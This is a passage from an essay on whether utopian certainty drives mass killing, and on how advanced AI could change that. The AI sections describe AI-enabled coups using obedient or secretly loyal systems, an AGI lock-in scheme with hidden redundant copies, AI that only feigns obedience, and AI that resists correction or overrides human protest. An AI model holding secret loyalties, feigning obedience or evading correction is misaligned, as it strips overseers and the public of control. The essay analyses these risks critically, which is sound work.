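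The two findings are compatible, because Skitka's team asked only about peaceful activism, and people may campaign out of hope even if fear is what drives them to kill. For the same reason, her results don't show that moral conviction makes people accept violence. Hopes and fears may also work differently in different people. In *Does Priming Utopian and Dystopian Mindsets affect Liberals and Conservatives Differently?*, Hudson, Li and Skitka prompted participants to think about good or bad outcomes of the Black Lives Matter protests (436 people) and the 2020 American election (509 people). They expected liberals to respond more to hopes and conservatives more to fears, but found only partial support for this.

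*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that comes closer to measuring certainty and cruelty together. It asked 1,084 people in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. Those who agreed were more likely to believe that some people, texts or traditions provide absolute truths that nobody should doubt. The correlation was about 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement correlated more weakly (0.21) with seeing other people as less than human.

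A correlation of 0.32 is moderate: certainty statistically accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in answers about hell. Religion may also explain part of the correlation, since many traditions teach both that scripture is infallible and that hell is just. The researchers had to exclude many careless or inconsistent participants, including 87% of those in Pakistan. Someone who endorses hell in a survey may also never harm anyone. Still, the result gives some reason to think that certainty and approval of extreme punishment go together, even among people without power.

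### Separating certainty from fear, hatred and ambition

A ruler can believe in a perfect final society, fear a coup, hate a minority and want to stay in office, all at the same time. But these motives would probably lead to different kinds of killing.

| Motive | Likely victims | When the killing would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about a final society | People whose way of life the plan would abolish | When they give it up |
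| Fear | People who might help an enemy | When the danger passes |
| Hatred | Everyone in a group, including children | When nobody in the group is left |
| Wish for power | Rivals, including fellow believers | When the ruler feels secure |

By this test, Stalin's campaigns had more than one cause. Collectivization took place in peacetime and fell on peasants who wanted to keep their farms, so it fits the first row best. The purge of the Red Army's officers, many of them loyal communists, looks much more like the result of fear or a wish for power. It made little sense as a way to protect the revolution, since it left the army badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later. The Nazis' murder of Jewish children points to hatred, although the Nazis also feared Jews because they believed in a Jewish world conspiracy.

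Private papers could help too. A ruler who talks about the final society in speeches but only about rivals in letters to his closest allies is probably using it as a pretext. The timing of accusations could also help. If certainty leads to fear, charges of sabotage should increase after the plan fails, even when no foreign enemy has become more dangerous.

The best historical evidence would come from governments that faced similar dangers with different beliefs. Korea seems to offer such a comparison because it split into two countries in the 1940s. When the North invaded in the summer of 1950, fear was enough to lead South Korea's government to execute tens of thousands of suspected leftists, though it was not promising anyone a perfect society. Since the split, North Korea's government has kept its people poor and imprisoned its critics in labor camps, while South Korea has become a rich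 democracy. The North's later record fits Popper's prediction about criticism better than it fits a simple link between utopia and mass killing, although foreign support and the Kim family's wish to stay in power also help explain it.

An experiment could test a small part of this question. Researchers could tell some participants that a policy is certain to end poverty and others that it will probably help, and tell half of each group that the policy's opponents are dangerous. They could ask everyone how harshly the government should treat those opponents. If certainty increased support for harsh treatment only when the opponents seemed dangerous, both Berlin and Leader Maynard would be partly right.

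Mass executions and the mass use of labor camps in the Soviet Union ended soon after Stalin died in 1953, but the official aim did not change. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted a program promising to build communism within twenty years. Perhaps its leaders no longer believed this as firmly as Lenin had, and they had less need of force because the farms were already collective. Even so, a government can promise a final society, and set a date for it, without killing on Stalin's scale. The Soviet government did continue to censor its critics until the second half of the 1980s.

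## How advanced AI would change what a person with a fixed plan could do

Soviet censorship loosened because a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, changed the policy. In August 1991, officials who wanted to reverse his reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Earlier rulers with a fixed aim all depended on people who could refuse an order, or who could drop the plan after the ruler died.

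Advanced AI might end that dependence. Suppose the president of the country in the sixty-year village example is sure the plan is right and controls an AI system that does whatever she orders. The system outperforms human experts at almost everything and can run both offices and robots. Nobody has such a system, but AI is improving quickly, and current models can already carry out long software tasks with little supervision.

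### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

To move millions of people out of the cities, the president would once have needed drivers, clerks and police officers, many with relatives there. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this need. Once AI systems and robots can do these jobs, a leader could replace her staff with systems loyal only to her. If the remaining workers went on strike, AI could do their work too. After taking full control, she could replace even her closest allies.

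She might not have to break any rules to get such systems. As commander-in-chief, she has a respectable reason to ask for military robots that obey her. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country in a tense standoff with a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so they follow some illegal orders. The robots would not have to make up the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

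People outside government could try this too. The head of an AI company might build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to him. Those systems could build the same loyalty into later systems they help design, and the army might eventually use some of these. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that a single fanatic with an obedient, superintelligent AI could do enormous harm without controlling a state.

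A coup of this kind needs AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and its opponents must have nothing comparable. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model that is good at hacking, argues that a smaller group could disrupt important targets at the right moment as such abilities spread. That is plausible, but shutting down a country's payment system is much easier than resettling its people.

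The president also takes a risk by relying on AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI only appears to obey her, she may be giving it control of the country.

Even if robots carry out a ruler's every order, she loses a warning that human soldiers can give. When a loyal regiment refuses to load families onto trucks, she learns that people who support her think she has gone too far.

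### Successors who change the aim

Most rulers don't last sixty years, and the next president might prefer cities and abandon the plan. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove this obstacle as well. They thought AGI would make it technically feasible to lock in values or institutions, making them very hard or impossible to change. An AGI could preserve a detailed statement of someone's values, and institutions built on AGI could pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years.

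Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out how this might work. The president could proceed as follows.

1. She writes the village plan into a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. She gives this AGI control over the police and military robots, and orders it to stop anyone from building others.
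3. She stores copies of it in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. When later versions have learned new things, she or the system reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

Courts argue about what a constitution's framers meant, but the original AGI would still be available to answer questions about what was meant. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

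The president might also avoid having a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Or the president could design the next generation to like village life, so that she would not need informers or camps because nobody would want to rebel. The villagers' approval would be even weaker evidence than the thanks of a man leaving a re-education camp, since he at least had views of his own before he went in.

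A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each decade. It has about a 35% chance of lasting one century and a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries. If instead the risk is 10% over the first ten years, 5% over the next twenty, 2.5% over the next forty, and keeps halving as the periods double, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

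These figures are invented, and MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He expects only that the next several decades will determine a substantial part of how good the long-term future will be. But the possibility of lock-in changes the earlier case for force. When a planner promised a society that would last thousands of years, critics could once reply that no government lasts that long. If AI can make one last, the promised benefit becomes more believable, but so does a lasting tyranny. Lock-in also removes the chance to correct mistakes, and that chance matters most when their consequences will last longest.

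The president could still change her mind. MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to, because moral progress often depends on open debate and a dictator need never meet anyone who disagrees. He also thinks people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs, which would let a zealot choose unshakeable certainty. If the president did this, premise 7 would not become true. The villages might still be failing, and the evidence would still be a reason to stop, but she could no longer respond to it.

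### Forecasts that work

Popper saw that frightened people keep bad news from their ruler, but AI could give the ruler some of it. The president's system could estimate each village's harvest from satellite pictures and weigh the grain as it arrived, without relying on an official who is afraid to report a shortage. MacAskill expects advanced AI to model complicated systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, so that leaders make fewer mistakes that lose them power.

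More accurate forecasts from AI would weaken the objection from uncertainty. Dewey wanted evidence that a revolutionary's methods would work, and a system with a long record of accurate forecasts could supply some. Jones's principle against utopian violence allows exceptions when the evidence is compelling, so it offers less protection as forecasting improves.

Better forecasts could also make the president less violent. The system might predict that the villages will go hungry in the fifteenth year, or that paying people to move will work as well as forcing them. Governments have often used force because they wrongly thought nothing else would work. But for a planner who expects an enormous future good, even a tiny advantage for force can be decisive. Earlier planners could only guess at such an advantage, but a very good forecasting system might measure it, and the president could then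 justify force with a calculation.

She can't learn from a forecast which society to want, however. The system may predict that in forty years villagers will have fewer choices of work than city people have now, and that 80% of the villagers will say they are content. She still has to decide how much contentment matters compared with choice, and a value pluralist denies that there is one correct answer. Asking the future villagers wouldn't settle the question either if the plan includes schooling them to approve of it.

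Popper also argued that nobody can predict what people will later learn. MacAskill suggests that society might reach "technological maturity", a point at which it has made essentially every technological discovery it ever will. After that, new inventions could no longer disrupt the plan. But the president has to choose her aim long before then, when she has the most to learn. Even a society with no inventions left to make could find out that it had been treating some people badly.

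### Persuading people instead of forcing them

According to premise 3, bringing about the final society takes force. But if AI could persuade the city dwellers to move, the president wouldn't need force.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In most of their experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI,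 compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell the two apart.

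AI also changed what people did with money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by less than 7 pence.

But among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

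Secret persuasion worked far less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

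One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and prompts about economics. Even among people who did receive the chatbot's argument, its passing remarks had an estimated effect only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than other participants did and were less willing to keep using it.

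Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments assigning people a chatbot conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation. The president could, by banning competing chatbots and requiring every worker to spend fifteen minutes a week discussing villages with hers, and the weekly repetition could renew the effect if it faded. Nobody has tested what years of this would do, and agreeing with a policy in a survey is much easier than giving up one's home. But compulsory conversation is also coercion, so she would be using force to get agreement instead of to move people. The half of her opponents who still said no after these conversations would remain in the cities.

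### Room for people who disagree

Rival plans clash partly because land, food and labor are scarce. If AI and robots made everything cheap, the president could leave the city people a city with its own power stations and food supply. A woman who wanted to leave a village could get a flat and an income, so a lack of money would not keep her there. It would also be much easier to provide for the many communities Nozick imagined.

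How much this helps depends on what the president wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who call some values "resource-compatible". For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society that is both blissful and wise. Someone who wants a pleasant village for her friends would also be easy to satisfy. But fanatics often want everything, and they may object to how people live on the other side of the world.

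Suppose the president values each life in a village equally and gives life in a city no value. If she leaves a tenth of the country's resources to city people, she achieves a tenth less than she could have, whether the country can support fifty million people or fifty billion. As the country gets richer, that tenth matters just as much to her, and the absolute amount she gives up grows. Abundance makes tolerance a small sacrifice only for people who at some point have enough, or who also care about others getting what they want.

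A separate city would threaten her plan even if it took nothing from the village, because the villagers would see its lights every night and be reminded of the rival aim. She may therefore close the road between the two places, even though there is plenty of room for both.

### Flattering and candid advisers

The president will probably ask her AI whether the plan is right. Current models tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In the paper's experiments, a single exchange with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. *Sycophantic AI increases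 attitude extremity and overconfidence* found, in three experiments with 3,285 people, that agreeable chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect, but people preferred the agreeable ones.

Careful reasoning may not protect a person with a fixed plan from an AI that agrees with her. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into false certainty by suggesting an idea to an AI, hearing that it is good, becoming more confident and returning with a bolder version.

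The president starts 80% sure that the village plan is right. She believes her adviser is candid, and that a candid adviser would approve of a plan 90% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. One approval should raise her confidence to about 95%, and a second, independent one to about 99%. If the adviser's first response were disapproval instead, her confidence should fall from 80% to about 33%.

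But if the adviser approves of everything, its approval is no evidence that the plan is right, and the chance that it is right remains 80%. Two flattering answers are still enough to raise her confidence past 97%, the level at which permanently imposing a plan became the better choice in the earlier worked example.

Flattery doesn't always have this effect. Human Progress reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings. The AI they consulted was measurably sycophantic, offering more considerations in favor of what they already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. One likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions some things a person hasn't thought of. People making a single decision may also want to get it right, whereas someone who has staked her career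 on a plan may mainly want reassurance.

A candid AI could help the president more than any minister could, because it has no career to protect. After Peng Dehuai lost his post as defense minister for criticizing the Great Leap Forward, other Chinese officials had reason to stay quiet. But the president also decides how the AI is trained, so she can replace it if it keeps finding fault. The more certain she is of her plan, the more its objections will look to her like a malfunction.

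### When the AI does what a fanatic wants

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that alignment doesn't help if the person giving the orders is a fanatic. On this view, the worst futures may come from AI that works exactly as its owner intended. An AI perfectly aligned with Stalin's intentions, for example, would have carried out his purges more efficiently.

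Some researchers have proposed that AI should instead do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. The essay applies this proposal to an imaginary theocrat who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. Learning the truth would mean accepting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He may also think that new knowledge should never change a believer's mind, and he may wish to be more devout rather than more thoughtful. An AI that tried to work out his deepest wishes might therefore protect his beliefs and reshape the world to match them.

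This is a good objection to the proposal, but the prediction about fanatics is a guess, and some do change. The writer Arthur Koestler joined the German Communist Party in 1931, left in 1938 over Stalin's show trials, and then wrote a famous novel against them. But he could read other accounts of the trials, and he had no state to run. The result also depends on which part of the proposal comes first. The theocrat may lose his reasons for persecuting people if the AI has to begin by giving him accurate beliefs, but if it begins with the person he wishes to be, he may never consider the evidence.

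The essay expresses more hope for training AI on moral principles that don't depend on its user, as long as reasonable people choose them. A reader from Indonesia argued in the comments that danger also comes from confident, apparently rational outlooks whose supporters see them as universal and benevolent, and cited American support for the Indonesian killings of 1965–66. People who choose principles for everyone's AI could have such an outlook without suspecting it. A co-author replied that liberal democracies can correct themselves through a free press, courts and elections. Another reader warned liberals not to assume that the crimes of liberal governments have nothing to do with liberalism, and the co-author agreed that complacency would be a mistake.

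The co-author's reply is convincing about the past. But newspapers and courts can correct a government only if officials obey judges and somebody is willing to leak documents. If the president has replaced her officials with AI that obeys her, these safeguards are much weaker.

According to the essay, a fanatic is not the most likely person to control advanced AI. It lists only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output, and most leading AI companies are American. The more likely danger is that someone already close to the most powerful systems becomes too sure of a plan, or that a fanatic takes power in a country that has such systems.

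### Refusal and human control

AI companies can try to build the missing check into their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic argues that people who seized power have always needed many others to cooperate, so AI that takes over those jobs should also be able to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend such rules for similar reasons.

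Microsoft has a different concern, that AI itself might escape control. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, called for a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. A model built on this principle would have to allow people to shut it down, and would have to leave unfinished any task it could complete only by breaking its limits.

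Suppose the president orders her AI to empty a city. A model that follows Anthropic's rule should refuse if it recognizes the order as part of an illegitimate seizure of power. Whether a model built around human control obeys depends on what its rules forbid and who is entitled to give it orders. If the president wrote the rules and is the only person in charge, the model would prioritize her control.

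But a model that can refuse may refuse wrongly. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each accuse the other of acting illegally, and the AI may lack the facts to tell who is right. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments. They also note that a leader could use AI to write a justification that persuades military systems that her coup is lawful. And a model so sure of its own judgment that it resisted correction would, like the president, have a fixed aim and no reason to listen to anyone.

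Human control protects people against that kind of AI, and an AI's willingness to refuse protects them against a leader who uses an obedient one. These protections are partly compatible. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, so Claude may decline to take part but should not lie or sabotage anything to avoid being shut down or retrained. This limits the harm a mistaken model can do, since refusing to empty a city is much less dangerous than taking control of the city to keep the president out.

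If the president controls the training, she can also shut down the model that refused and train another that won't. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want independent auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. The president would then have to replace the model and also win over the auditors, as well as the suppliers and commanders who controlled the other systems.

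## Whether open-ended goals for a world with AI escape the argument

Popper's objections apply directly to a president who wants everyone to live in villages, because she has a blueprint for society. Many people who think about the long-term effects of AI want humanity to survive and have a very good future, but they leave open what that future will look like. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru still think their outlook is dangerous.

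### The charge against longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for longtermism and six other outlooks, including effective altruism and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper, which traces the ambition to build AGI to these ideas.

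Torres, a former longtermist, argued in Truthdig's 2023 article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* that any worldview combining belief in a future of near-infinite value with broadly utilitarian reasoning could easily lead believers to accept mass killing. Those two ideas are close to premises 4 and 5.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposed that 10^10 people could live around each. That makes 10^23 people at a time, so every second of delay loses more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

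Bostrom concluded from this that standard utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, rather than on hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time.

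A utilitarian who accepts this has little reason to use force to reach the stars sooner, but an enormous reason to stop anyone who might cause extinction. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, whom Torres quotes, illustrated the danger by imagining that the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If only the eight billion people now alive count, stopping him would save 8,000 lives on average, which could not justify killing the 80 million people in Germany. If 10^23 future people count, stopping him would save 10^17 lives on average, and a president who took the arithmetic literally might order a nuclear attack. Häggström said this reminded him too much of the old saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

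The president in this story overlooks the risk that a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war. The chance that such a war would end humanity is surely higher than one in a million, so the attack would be a mistake by Bostrom's own standard. But someone could invent a case in which the massacre carried no such risk, so only a limit on what people may do for a good outcome rules it out in every case.

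Wanting to prevent extinction requires no view about the best society, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. If humanity stayed on Earth permanently, in comfort, it would give up nearly all the lives Bostrom counted, so his utilitarian would have to regard that as a catastrophe too. People who campaign for such a future would then look like a threat to be overcome. Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, is one of them.

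### What longtermists reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objects that the label “TESCREAL” lumps opponents together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AGI to kill everyone, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of the sick and starving. They share some assumptions, such as that AI will transform the world, but Brennan compares these to the assumptions Republicans and Democrats share about voting and free speech.

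Brennan is right that a label covering both men predicts very little about what either will do. But their disagreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because Popper feared rival utopians, each sure that the other is blocking the way. The premises someone accepts are a better guide than the label to whether the argument applies to them.

Brennan says that most longtermists reject Torres's conclusion. They treat arguments for killing people to reduce a tiny risk as paradoxes to solve, and Beckstead and Thomas's work on tiny probabilities is one attempt to solve them. Many talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. When Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor, turned out to have committed an enormous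 fraud, the movement condemned the fraud.

Brennan refuses to follow the reasoning to its extreme conclusions because a person who believes a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right. Berlin would have agreed. Brennan also admits that nobody has found a principled place to stop, and that people change the subject when asked how they chose theirs. This is a weakness on the justifying reading, since a longtermist who keeps premises 4 and 5 but declines to act on them has good instincts but an inconsistent theory. On the causal reading, those instincts may be enough to escape the argument.

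Torres's best evidence concerns Yudkowsky, who in 2023 called for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AGI, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he replied that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because that would still leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres points out that this would permit more than eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky's answer has the form of premise 4, with no limit on deaths short of extinction.

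But the case for the treaty doesn't depend on people settling the stars. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone expects it to kill 800 million living people on average, and could support enforcing a ban for their sake. Brennan notes that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research but doesn't say how to enforce it. Torres quotes leaked minutes of a 2022 workshop at which someone proposed killing AI researchers. This is alarming, but so far it is evidence of talk rather than violence, and Torres concedes that it isn't clear how serious the participants were.

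### Executives who call their utopia inevitable

People who run AI companies make larger promises than most longtermists. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Ten both promised a nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 2024, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Every text except a manifesto by Andreessen acknowledged risks, but all 13 then favored technology, for example by proposing a technical fix.

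The group's views varied widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote hopeful texts that also proposed political and legal safeguards and denied that progress is automatic. Sundar Pichai of Google moved from a balanced position in 2020 to a strongly favorable one in 2025. Pérez-Urbina scored the texts by coding individual sentences and treats the scores as a rough guide. The coding counts a technical answer to a risk as excessive faith in technology, which seems unfair when the answer is good, such as better security against hackers.

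None of this is a case for unlimited coercion. If utopia is inevitable, nobody needs to force it on anyone, so premise 3 is false. Like Marx, the executives mostly offer a direction and few details. Andreessen comes closest to premise 6 when he blames his opponents for the deaths of sick children.

The claim of inevitability also makes consent seem irrelevant. A town can vote on whether to allow a data center, but a vote would seem pointless if the outcome were inevitable. It is a strange claim to make about AI, which companies are spending vast sums to build. If those companies could stop, they are choosing the future for people who might have refused it, and they should justify that choice to them.

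### A way station instead of a destination

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks people should aim at neither a utopia nor whatever the market produces. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) argues that every generation has been confident about the perfect society, and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to wiser descendants.

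He also thinks piecemeal reform is inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Many huge problems will come at once, and people will need a way to decide which matter most. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for better security. A reformer who just attacks the most urgent evil might choose the cures and lose something more important later.

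MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a society that doesn't know its final destination but is well placed to find and reach a very good one. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life, and to high ground, which helps lost travelers see where they might go. It would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, trade, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, which are useful whatever people end up wanting. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

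His precise definition is more demanding. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a society with a 55% chance of reaching 100 and a 45% chance of dying out scores 55 and counts as a viatopia. A society certain to reach 45 does not, though most people would rather live in it.

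MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that value can be measured so exactly. It requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of a terrible one, and the gamble does not meet this standard. He also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so someone can hold that a future is not near-best if a dictator seized power to create it, however pleasant it becomes. A person who holds this view can reject premise 5, but a utilitarian could use the same definition and still accept the premise.

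David Mathers, who commented on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer is that useful things are easier to identify than final ends. Parents who disagree about whether their daughter should be a nun or an engineer can agree that she should learn to read. But they may not agree on the school, since a devout father may think that a school open to every idea would rule out a life of faith. MacAskill's list has the same problem, because people can agree on a general aim and still disagree about what it requires. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society that helps better arguments to win needs someone to judge them.

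Whoever designs the debate could therefore settle its result without naming a final society. MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. But the convention had no women or enslaved people among its delegates, and it protected the slave trade. The people a process leaves out are the most likely to notice what is wrong with it, so an open process has to let them challenge its rules as well as its decisions.

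### The long reflection and the people who can't wait

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the best society would be before making choices it can't reverse. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. He adds that the reflection may not need to be long, since superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking in a short time.

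About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them, so waiting could have victims. Bostrom discussed utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and so see no loss when a possible person is never born. They have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

The acceptable delay in developing advanced AI depends enormously on whether future people count. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. In the extreme case where advanced AI would prevent every death, this justifies a delay of about 16 months, because about 80 million people would die in that time. Bostrom's standard utilitarian, who also counts future people, would accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction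 in risk. A long delay for the sake of future people could therefore be another case of what Popper condemned, sacrificing one generation for later ones.

The proposed reflection, however, would postpone only choices that might permanently close off futures people have reason to want, such as sending out machines to claim distant galaxies. Curing malaria closes off no such future, so it could go ahead. But if the AI that would find the cures might also escape human control, someone has to decide how many deaths from disease to accept for how much safety, and the patients should have a say in that decision.

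### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed another way of giving the decision to humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants.

Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligent AI to work out what everyone would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. He meant this as a starting point. The AI would find out what system humanity wanted, and might then replace itself with that system or shut down.

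He chose this approach to avoid imposing his own values. He objected that others who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. As a test, he asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and then tried to follow that advice himself. He wouldn't want them to program in their present beliefs, so he concluded that he shouldn't program in his own.

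The proposal nevertheless resembles the official's claim that a peasant really wants to join the collective farm. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wrote that, among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's will while Fred protests. But he thought AI needed different precautions, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. The AI could override Fred's present decision if it could predict that a wiser Fred would be horrified by that decision.

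Such an AI would have much better evidence than the official and would consult everyone's wishes instead of one party's, but Fred still couldn't check the result. His protest would be one more fact for the AI to consider, and it might conclude that he would withdraw the protest if he understood. If the AI had made a mistake, it would not have to treat anything Fred said as evidence of the mistake.

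Yudkowsky considered several protections. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future, and a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. Later in the same essay, he decided that these rules might not belong in the starting design because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He also suggested a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI began and answer only yes or no. That is a real check, but it relies on one person and works only once.

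He declined to include a bill of rights, though he admitted it was "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity, even after this idealizing, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. But he observed that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. A programmer who leaves out the minority's right to vote has made a choice about the minority, and a riskier one than including it. Protecting their vote keeps them able to say that the majority is wrong, without dictating what society they should live in.

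There may also be no single answer for the AI to find. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to resemble the computer scientist and lose interest in everything he cares about now. If he had studied scripture before mathematics, he might have wanted something else, so an AI that picks the order of his lessons may be choosing his wishes for him.

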